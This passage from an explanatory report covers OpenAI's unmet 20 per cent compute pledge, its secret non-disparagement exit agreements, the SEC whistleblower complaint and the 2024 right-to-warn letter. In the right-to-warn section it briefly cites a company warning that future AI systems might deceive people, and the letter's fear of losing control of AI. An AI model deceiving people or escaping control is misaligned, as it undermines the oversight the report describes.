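Altman first responded that he was very sad to see Leike leave and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". On 18 May, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and set out their strategy in a longer statement, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They pointed to their teams' work to release GPT-4 safely and to the Preparedness Framework, rules for assessing dangerous capabilities that OpenAI had adopted in 2023. They wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would be safe enough to release, and that they would accept delays for this reason.

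Altman and Brockman did not deny the shortage of computing power or mention the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI told the press that it was redistributing the disbanded team's work across the company, and it did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

The company addressed the pledge only after senators asked about it. In the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues cited Kahn's report and asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Their question referred to 20 per cent of the company's computing resources, without the qualifier "secured to date".

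Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. In his answer on the pledge, he gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. Altman repeated the point on X the next day, saying that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its*).

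Kwon was partly right about the original wording, since OpenAI had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute, but they were to contribute to aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, OpenAI described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as existing work, separate from the new team's. If "safety efforts" now included that work, OpenAI could meet much of the commitment with computing power it would have used anyway.

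Altman's version also left out that the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by the time it was made. A reader could easily take the new wording as a promise of a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2024, which in the worked example is three times the amount pledged. OpenAI had made the promise sound larger while letting more kinds of work count towards it, and outsiders still had no way to check whether the company was keeping it.

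### An undisclosed practice

The shortfall in computing power is not an incident in the sense used here. The pledge was about resources, and nobody has linked the shortfall to a particular test that OpenAI skipped as a result. The shortfall also has no specific date. OpenAI did dissolve the team in May 2024, but it confirmed this to the press within days.

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI gave the team a small share of its computing power quarter after quarter and routinely refused requests for more. The company's allocation records could confirm or disprove this without anyone having to judge whether the safety culture was good enough.

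OpenAI also kept this practice from the public, which had a good claim to know because the company had used the 20 per cent commitment to show it was serious about safety and to recruit researchers. It left the promise in place for ten months without disclosing how little computing power the team was getting. If Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, at least one senior executive knew the public had been given a misleading picture. There is less reason to think OpenAI hid the shortage from its directors, at least in 2023, because Sutskever sat on the board until November while he was leading the team. It is unknown whether anyone told the directors who came after him.

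## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Jan Leike was unusual among the people who left OpenAI in early 2024 because he criticized the company publicly. On 17 May, the day of his posts, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which offered an explanation for why most of the others had stayed silent. It reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

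Five days later, Vox published a second report by the same journalist, with copies of the main documents. In July the press learned that one or more insiders had also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Outsiders can read much of what OpenAI wrote, so they can check far more of this story than of Jones's account of a bypass or Leike's account of a shortage of computing power.

### What departing staff had to sign

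OpenAI paid its employees partly in salary and partly in units, its form of equity, which often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. The units vested on a schedule in the employee's contract, and staff assumed that vested units were theirs to keep. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell their units on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company occasionally let current and former staff sell some of their equity.

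Employees who left received a separation letter. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue a former employer, and the employer usually pays something extra for it. In the agreement that Vox examined, OpenAI offered only the equity that the employee had already earned. It also asked for much more than a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses:

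- Secrecy. The employee had to keep the terms of the agreement "completely confidential", "now and forever", and could not disclose them to any other person.
- Non-disparagement. A clause of this type forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI's covered disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party, made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
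- Liability. An employee who broke these promises was liable for all the damages that OpenAI might suffer as a result. The clause set no upper limit.

The post interpreted another clause, on interference with OpenAI's business, as prohibiting almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and its authors conceded that he might be right. The agreement's ban on criticism did not depend on how this clause was interpreted.

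The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement much more effective. Former employees could not disclose what they had signed, so outsiders could not tell whether someone who never criticized OpenAI had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them. Current employees could not learn from former colleagues what they would have to sign when they left.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, even though the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative answered that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the company replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord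 Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most former employees gave in and signed. When one declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units, but he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while making that equity close to worthless to someone who needed the money.

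OpenAI based these threats on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity. These documents included the 60-day condition, gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and let it decide who could sell in a tender offer.

It is unclear how many people signed. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 might have, based on a count of the former staff who could be found, not of signatures. According to the post, OpenAI had used lifelong bans on criticism since at least 2017. A former employee from that year replied that his own agreement had not threatened his equity, because OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and he had none. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, when OpenAI set up its commercial company.

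### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He declined to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI, though he wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say.

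TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent or so of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family had about $2.35 million, or roughly $350,000 without the equity. The table shows the choices OpenAI's terms gave someone in his position.

| Choice | What happens to $2 million in vested units | Freedom to criticize OpenAI |
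|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | The employee keeps them | None, for life |
| Sign and later criticize | OpenAI can cancel them and claim damages | The criticism is a breach of contract |
| Refuse, under the original threat | OpenAI can cancel them | Full |
| Refuse, under the later threat | The employee keeps them but cannot sell in tender offers | Full |

Even the last two choices did not allow anyone to reveal company secrets. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Giving up the money allowed him to call OpenAI irresponsible, but he could not publish an internal test result to prove it.

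Piper reported that Kokotajlo had confirmed he had to give up a huge sum to leave without signing. OpenAI's later statements suggest that he may not have lost it. On 22 May the company told Vox that it had never taken away vested equity and never would, even from people who had not signed, which should have included him. But he could not have known this in April. A threat to cancel equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, as long as they believe it.

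Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also mattered because it left him free to discuss the agreement. Someone who had signed would have broken the contract by telling a reporter about it, so the public had little chance of learning the terms until someone refused and spoke, or leaked the papers.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI did not answer Piper before she published. Afterwards, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

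Altman responded on X on 18 May. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and said the company had never used it. He took responsibility and said he was embarrassed, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it was his fault it had lasted so long.

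Vox's documents cast doubt on both men's accounts. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that contained the threat. The letter stated the threat plainly to the person leaving, so Kwon could hardly have read it without noticing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement with the ban on criticism. He also signed a version dated 29 April 2024. By Kwon's account, the team had noticed the problem roughly a week earlier.

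Altman's signature is on the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. All three signatures on the signature page are his. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into these documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused and said it was working to fix the problem.

Gizmodo said the documents suggest Altman knew that OpenAI could reduce an employee's vested equity to zero. Business Insider more cautiously said that Vox's report questioned his claim that he didn't know. Both relied on the documents Vox had published, so they add no independent evidence. Altman's signatures prove that he approved the terms and could have read them, but not that he did, because chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. But this power over vested equity is so unusual that a lawyer would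 probably have pointed it out. His claim of ignorance seems doubtful, though nobody has published an email or meeting record that disproves it.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked the court to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, attached a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them.

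Markov's declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told his staff, but weaker evidence that what he said was false. According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman told a company-wide meeting that he hadn't known the clause existed, and Vox published the documents with his signature soon afterwards. (Futurism also wrote that employees had to sign these agreements early in their time at OpenAI, but they signed them on leaving.) Markov seems to have relied on those same documents to conclude that Altman was lying, and the press accounts of his declaration mention no conversation or message in which Altman discussed the terms.

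Markov had moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which could give him a reason to damage his old employer. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to what he said about Altman. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions, so the court did not test Markov's claim at that stage.

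OpenAI could have hidden the practice even if Altman did not know about it. The company's representatives wrote the emails about seven-day deadlines, and its lawyers and executives prepared and signed the papers. People inside OpenAI therefore knew what it was asking of departing staff, and the agreement stopped those staff from telling anyone else.

### The release of former staff

On 22 May, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The exception probably applied to some of the most senior people, who could negotiate such terms. The company told Vox that it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

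At first it was hard to tell how many people OpenAI had released from non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported only five who had said so publicly and asked other former employees to come forward. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are statements that a company has received no secret government order. The company takes the statement down if it receives one. If several former colleagues said they were free to speak, another's silence would be more informative.

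The replies to the post suggest that the number was low because former employees were unsure whether they could disclose their release. One wanted to announce his, then noticed that the secrecy clause might still forbid him to reveal that he had been under any obligation. He asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it, though he added that he might have been unusually cautious. Later evidence suggests that OpenAI had sent the release to most people who had signed since 2019.

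In some of the emails, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement as a whole, but in others it released people only from the bans on criticism and on recruiting its staff. One recipient doubted the legal force of her email because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. She also thought a court would be unlikely to enforce the whole agreement. OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing someone for honest criticism after apologizing so publicly, but a cautious person could reasonably have wanted a signed document.

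OpenAI also kept control over tender offers. When Vox asked whether the company would exclude people from these sales, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether OpenAI would exclude people who had refused to sign or had criticized the company. On 1 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided its right to cancel vested equity, according to a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted, but the remarks quoted in the story did not mention tender offers.

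### The letter to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for one or more OpenAI insiders, sent a seven-page letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler. It refers to a formal complaint that his client or clients had already filed with the SEC, with copies of OpenAI's agreements attached.

The letter is public, but the complaint is not. According to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the details of the complaint and the identities of those behind it must remain confidential. Despite the press release's title, the leaked document was the letter. The Washington Post obtained it from a source in Congress and reported on it on 13 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Senator Chuck Grassley's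 office also shared a copy, which it had received from whistleblowers.

The letter refers to "one or more" whistleblowers, so their number is unknown. Their anonymity matters less than it would for a claim about a safety review, because their evidence consists of contracts, which the SEC can read without knowing who supplied them. The public can check less of the complaint. The documents Vox published show what some people signed when they left OpenAI, but Kohn also complained about contracts people had to sign to be hired, and nobody has shown that the complaint's exhibits are the documents Vox published.

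Kohn based his case on Rule 21F-17(a), an SEC rule under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created a programme to protect and reward people who report violations of securities law. The rule forbids any action that would hinder someone from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose.

The rule covers "any person", so it applies to private companies as well as those listed on a stock exchange. Private companies also sell securities, and they can break securities law by deceiving their investors. OpenAI raised billions of dollars from investors and gave equity to its staff, so an employee could have information that the SEC had a legitimate interest in hearing.

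But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper. If OpenAI were to tell investors that it had completed a safety test it had skipped, an employee could report this to the SEC as possible fraud, and OpenAI could not use a contract to stop her. If the company skipped the test and told investors nothing about it, the link to securities law would be much less clear.

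Kohn also asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI had not broken a criminal law that forbids retaliation against people who give law enforcement truthful information about federal offences. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which made every federal agency responsible for reducing the technology's risks. The order helps to explain why Kohn thought the SEC should treat the case as urgent, but the argument about the contracts does not depend on it.

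### The four alleged violations

Kohn listed four violations and cited earlier SEC cases for each of them.

| What OpenAI's contracts allegedly did | Main precedent | Other cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| Banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC | Brink's (2022) | None |
| Required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities | KBR (2015) | BlueLinx, Guggenheim Securities, Brink's |
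| Required secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities rules | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | None |
| Made employees give up whistleblower awards | BlueLinx (2016) | Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet, Gaia |

The precedent for the complaint about non-disparagement involves Brink's, a security company. Telling the SEC that a company misled its investors disparages the company, so a non-disparagement clause with no exception for such reports could deter people from making them. The OpenAI clause in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* covers statements to "any third party" and makes no exception for regulators. However, companies often put such exceptions in a separate clause, so this clause alone does not show whether OpenAI's contracts broke the rule.

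The SEC's first case about this kind of contract was against the engineering company KBR. To resolve it, KBR agreed to contact employees in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement and tell them that they did not need its general counsel's permission to speak to a government agency. Having to ask permission is a serious obstacle because it forces a whistleblower to identify herself to the company before she has reported anything.

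OpenAI could argue in its defence that it had already apologized and changed its exit documents by July 2024. Kohn also used the SEC's case against KBR to answer this argument. He pointed out that KBR had written its contract before the Dodd-Frank Act existed, and that the SEC sanctioned the company even though it agreed to correct the language and inform its employees. If the SEC treated OpenAI the same way, its May reforms would not protect it from a penalty for its earlier contracts.

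The J.P. Morgan Securities case is the closest match for the secrecy clause that Vox revealed. The firm paid $18 million in January 2024 after requiring clients to keep an agreement confidential, including "the existence or terms of this Agreement". OpenAI's clause similarly required employees to keep the terms secret from everyone. The J.P. Morgan case involved a broker's clients, not employees, but this probably matters little because the rule protects any individual who might speak to the SEC.

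The main precedent on waiving whistleblower awards is the case of BlueLinx, a building materials distributor. Under the Dodd-Frank programme, a whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. An employee who has waived the award may still report a violation, but she risks her career with no prospect of compensation. The clauses reproduced in the LessWrong post include no such waiver, so outsiders have only Kohn's word that OpenAI's contracts contained one.

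All four main cases settled, so no judge had to decide whether the SEC was interpreting its rule correctly. The settlements are good evidence of what the SEC was willing to penalize, but OpenAI could have contested the agency's interpretation in court.

Kohn asked the SEC for four remedies:

- OpenAI should hand over every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, so that the SEC could inspect it.
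- It should tell all current and former employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC.
- The SEC should fine OpenAI for every improper agreement.
- The SEC should direct OpenAI to correct the culture of secrecy that the contracts had created.

The notice to employees would have gone further than the May emails, which withdrew a ban on criticism, because OpenAI would also have had to tell people about a right to report.

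### Grassley's questions and the SEC's silence

Senator Grassley had campaigned for more than a decade against contracts that keep employees from speaking to the authorities. On 19 and 29 July, his staff asked OpenAI for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked him to answer three questions by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it in each case. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023.

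The question about permission was the most useful for finding out whether the contracts had affected safety. If OpenAI had refused a request, Grassley would have learned of a specific occasion when the company kept information from a regulator. Zero requests would have been harder to interpret, since people might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded in the Washington Post story, which the Press Herald reprinted, that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. She did not mention the exception for mutual clauses that the company had announced in May. Altman wrote on X that he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising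 concerns.

These replies partly answered Grassley's question about the new contracts, but did not include the number of requests or any information about investigations. A spokesperson for Grassley said that OpenAI had not yet provided the employment agreements his staff had asked for. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever sent him a full written answer.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over these contracts. It usually keeps its investigations confidential and may close one without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that it rejected the complaint. Without a finding by the SEC or a court, the claim that the contracts were illegal remains the whistleblowers' allegation, supported by their lawyer's reading of earlier cases.

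The SEC was still enforcing the rule on 22 May 2026, when it settled a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower awards, the fourth violation Kohn alleged. Foot Locker's agreements did not stop anyone from taking part in an SEC investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), but the waiver of awards was enough for a penalty. Foot Locker did not admit the findings and paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each of the 148 agreements.

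Morrison Foerster calls this a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. If the SEC fined OpenAI at the same rate for 500 agreements, the total would be $500,000, a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone had at stake. A fine of that size would be negligible for a company that investors valued at about $80 billion in 2024. An order to show the SEC every contract and write to every former employee would probably have mattered more.

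### A practice hidden by its own terms

OpenAI used the exit agreements for years as standard practice and applied them to departing staff as a matter of policy. Neither Vox's reports nor Kohn's letter describes a particular safety event that the agreements covered up. The email that gave someone seven days to sign was a specific event, but like the order to delete Jones's letter, it was an attempt to control what an insider could say.

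OpenAI hid its ban on criticism by former employees from the public, and the exit agreements required those who signed to keep it secret. The public had a good claim to know about the ban, because OpenAI asked people to trust it with a technology it called dangerous, and the views of former employees were among the few outside checks on whether it deserved that trust. Journalists, researchers and officials who noticed that these people rarely criticized OpenAI could not know that many of them had promised not to. The evidence is unusually strong because it includes the company's own documents, Altman's admission that the equity provision existed, and the emails in which OpenAI released people from the ban.

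How much criticism the agreements prevented is harder to determine. One former employee who had signed wrote on LessWrong that the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. She thought that confidentiality agreements, the fear of losing a company's cooperation, and the wish to seem neutral did more to stop people from criticizing AI companies.

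OpenAI's release let former staff criticize the company, but they were still bound by those confidentiality agreements and risked breaching them if they gave details. The right-to-warn letter, published in June, asked AI companies to solve this problem, among others.

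## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI began to release former staff from their promises not to criticize it. The signatories did not name any incident, but asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks, including by disclosing confidential information if nothing else had worked.

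### The argument for a right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* begins with risks that AI companies had already acknowledged, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems, which the signers thought could end in human extinction. Its references quote OpenAI's promise to operate "as if these risks are existential" and Google DeepMind's statement that future systems might deceive people or develop weapons. The signers could therefore treat the danger as agreed and focus their argument on who would find out if a company handled it badly.

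The signatories argued that the companies knew far more than they had published about their systems, their safeguards and the likely harms. They also argued that companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* (2024) describes one such duty at the time, under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI companies to disclose their plans for development and safety testing to the Department of Commerce.

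The signers doubted that all companies would share the rest of their information voluntarily, because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to change this. The obvious example of such a structure is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had lost most of its members after dismissing Altman, though the signers did not name OpenAI here.

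The signers argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. That claim is too strong if it covers every kind of concern, since Leike had publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities only weeks earlier. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, objected that staff at AI companies had always been free to discuss the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in public, provided they didn't reveal confidential information. But the claim does hold for the confidential details that would let an outsider check a concern.

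The letter's last premise was that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who reported fraud would have some legal protection, but one who reported a dangerous but lawful release might have none. The SEC rule in Kohn's complaint has the same limit.

The signers argued that not all companies could be relied on to share information voluntarily, yet they asked the companies for voluntary commitments. However, a promise not to punish staff is easier to monitor than a promise to publish test results, because an employee who suffers retaliation knows about it and can complain. Kokotajlo, one of the group's organizers, also wanted legislation. He told the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, that a transparent and democratically accountable body should oversee the technology.

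### The four principles

The signers asked each company to commit to four things:

1. It would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It would support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as staff appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
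4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The commitment on criticism would have ruled out clauses like those in OpenAI's exit agreements. The signers did not ask for an end to non-disclosure agreements, though The New York Times reported that they also wanted this. They accepted that companies could keep trade secrets, and their proposal limited when staff could reveal confidential information.

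Under these limits, a tester at the invented company that sells a chatbot to nurses could tell a newspaper that the company did too little to check doses, but she could not publish the model's design. The missing test on 3 March is a harder case because the company might call its release log a trade secret. The signers did not say who would decide what protection was appropriate.

The signatories said that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also said that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. A tester who wanted to report a missing test would therefore have to use that process, and could go to a newspaper only if it failed. If the company had never set one up, she could go to a newspaper straight away.

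This last commitment was the most controversial. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist, but he thought the signers were asking for "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. The blogger thezvi, who collected these exchanges in *OpenAI #8*, supported the other three commitments but thought this one went too far. He preferred that people with a grave enough reason break the rules and accept the consequences.

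According to thezvi, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the signers, defended it as a way to get companies to build a reporting process that people would use. A company that did not want its staff talking to newspapers could set one up. Achiam's objection therefore applies mainly to companies without an adequate process, where employees would have little but their own judgement to limit what they disclosed. The signers also did not say who would decide whether an existing process had failed.

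### The signatories and the companies' replies

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The five named signatories from OpenAI, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had all left the company. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was still at Google DeepMind, so he was the only named signatory whose criticism covered his current employer.

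The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Their support made the proposal more credible, but it is not evidence about what happened inside OpenAI.

Some of the coverage was inaccurate. The New York Times counted nine OpenAI insiders in the group, and *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024) listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers, although its only connection was that Nanda had once worked there. According to TIME's headline, the companies were hiding dangers from the public. The signers had claimed only that the companies held non-public information about risk, and did not accuse anyone of covering up a particular danger.

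OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems. It agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep talking to governments and civil society. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its Safety and Security Committee, run by board members and the company's own safety leaders. Barrabi reported that OpenAI also said it did not release products until safeguards were in place.

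The hotline met part of the request for an anonymous process, but the signers also wanted a route to regulators and an independent organization, and a way for staff to verify that the process was anonymous. In the replies the press quoted, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected any of the four commitments.

Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and its DeepMind division did not respond to TIME or Axios. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders at AI companies, later noted that Nanda was still at Google DeepMind, where he ran a research team.

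### Why the letter names no incident

The journalist Casey Newton criticized the letter's lack of detail on the day it appeared, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). He told readers not to expect startling allegations. He argued that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to their own companies' products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like. He thought readers who already feared AI would feel their fears were confirmed, while sceptics would see another warning without compelling evidence.

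Newton suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signers' charges seemed thin, and he concluded that staff should be able to talk openly about what they were seeing.

His description of the letter was fair. Confidentiality does not fully excuse the signers either, because OpenAI's products were public and the signers could have criticized a particular launch without revealing secrets. The complaint about safe development is weaker, because the signers were proposing a rule about who may speak, and a person can reasonably support that rule without having a plan for building AI safely.

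The signers do not seem to have published a direct answer to Newton. Kokotajlo gave an interview to Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast that Newton co-hosts, and the episode's reading list included the column. Hilton's explanation of the letter meets part of the criticism by connecting the proposal to a real policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though he did not present it as a reply. He called the framework thorough, but pointed out that the teams applying it might not get enough time to finish their work, and that an employee who saw the company break such a commitment could turn only to the company. He did not say that OpenAI had broken the framework.

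There are three plausible reasons the letter describes no specific incident. The signers may have known of incidents but been afraid to describe them or barred by contract from doing so. They may have known of none and been worried about future harm. Or they may have left incidents out so that readers would focus on the rule they wanted.

Kokotajlo said that the current employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, and they had reason to. Hilton wrote that under the agreements people signed on joining OpenAI, they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had recently retracted the clause, but it could still fire or sue people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had just said that he lost his job after sending the board a memo about security.

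Anonymity gives less protection to someone who describes a specific event than to someone who makes a general complaint. If only six people knew about a skipped test, the company could probably work out which of them had talked. Fear of being identified did not stop everyone, though. Two weeks earlier, anonymous insiders had given Kahn details about OpenAI's computing budgets.

The signers may have disclosed more in private. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. He told Gazetteer SF the following week that the OpenAI whistleblowers were examining every legal option. The group could have told a regulator about incidents that were never made public, though there is no evidence that it did.

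Nanda is the best example of a signatory who knew of nothing to report. He wrote that he had signed, but not because he currently had anything he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He may still have known of an event he did not want to discuss, but he was probably being candid, since nobody had required him to comment and his statement weakened the impression that the signatories were hinting at a scandal.

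Saunders's reasons that summer also concerned the future. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on its superalignment team, before leaving in February 2024. He told the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. In July he compared the company's work to building the Titanic, according to Inquirer's *Former OpenAI employee*. In an essay, he wrote that his team had been preparing for systems smarter than their makers, which nobody yet knew how to control.

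In *Scoop*, Marcus spoke to Saunders and two other former employees, who consistently described broken promises and lost faith in Altman. He wrote that their worry was not Q*, a rumoured secret breakthrough at OpenAI. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, likewise called the reasons for the recent departures "process oriented", but he illustrated this with quotations from Leike and Kokotajlo that were already public.

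The departures also look more like a gradual loss of confidence than a response to one shocking event. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He said those who left had not coordinated their exits and were "individually giving up".

Kokotajlo's forecasts help explain why someone could be alarmed without having seen an incident. In June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Someone with these expectations could consider a company reckless even if it had never had an accident, because he feared its future models rather than its current ones.

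On the day the letter was published, Kokotajlo told the New York Times about an event he considered serious, a test of GPT-4 in India that he said had lacked the required safety approval. Microsoft denied this. Since he was willing to describe the test to a newspaper, fear of disclosing it cannot explain why the letter leaves it out.

The signers most likely left out the disputed story about Microsoft and OpenAI because they wanted a rule for the whole industry. They addressed advanced AI companies in general, and Nanda said he particularly wanted to show that the campaign was not only about OpenAI. Hilton hoped for support from people with very different worries about AI, and the story would have made that support harder to get. The two signers from Google DeepMind may also have been unwilling to vouch for events at another company.

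None of these people has said outright that the group left events out to help the campaign, so that explanation remains an inference. Kokotajlo also weakened any such strategy when he gave the India story to the press on the day of the launch. Still, the explanation fits his conduct better than the other two. Nanda probably had no incident to report. Nobody can say which explanation fits the six anonymous signers, whose reasons may have differed.

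### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

Drafts of the letter would be the most direct evidence of why it describes no specific event. If an early draft described one, messages between the signers might show whether they cut it on legal advice or because it distracted from the proposal. If no draft did, it would be more likely that most signers had nothing specific to report. Lessig's advice would also help, but lawyers normally have to keep such advice confidential.

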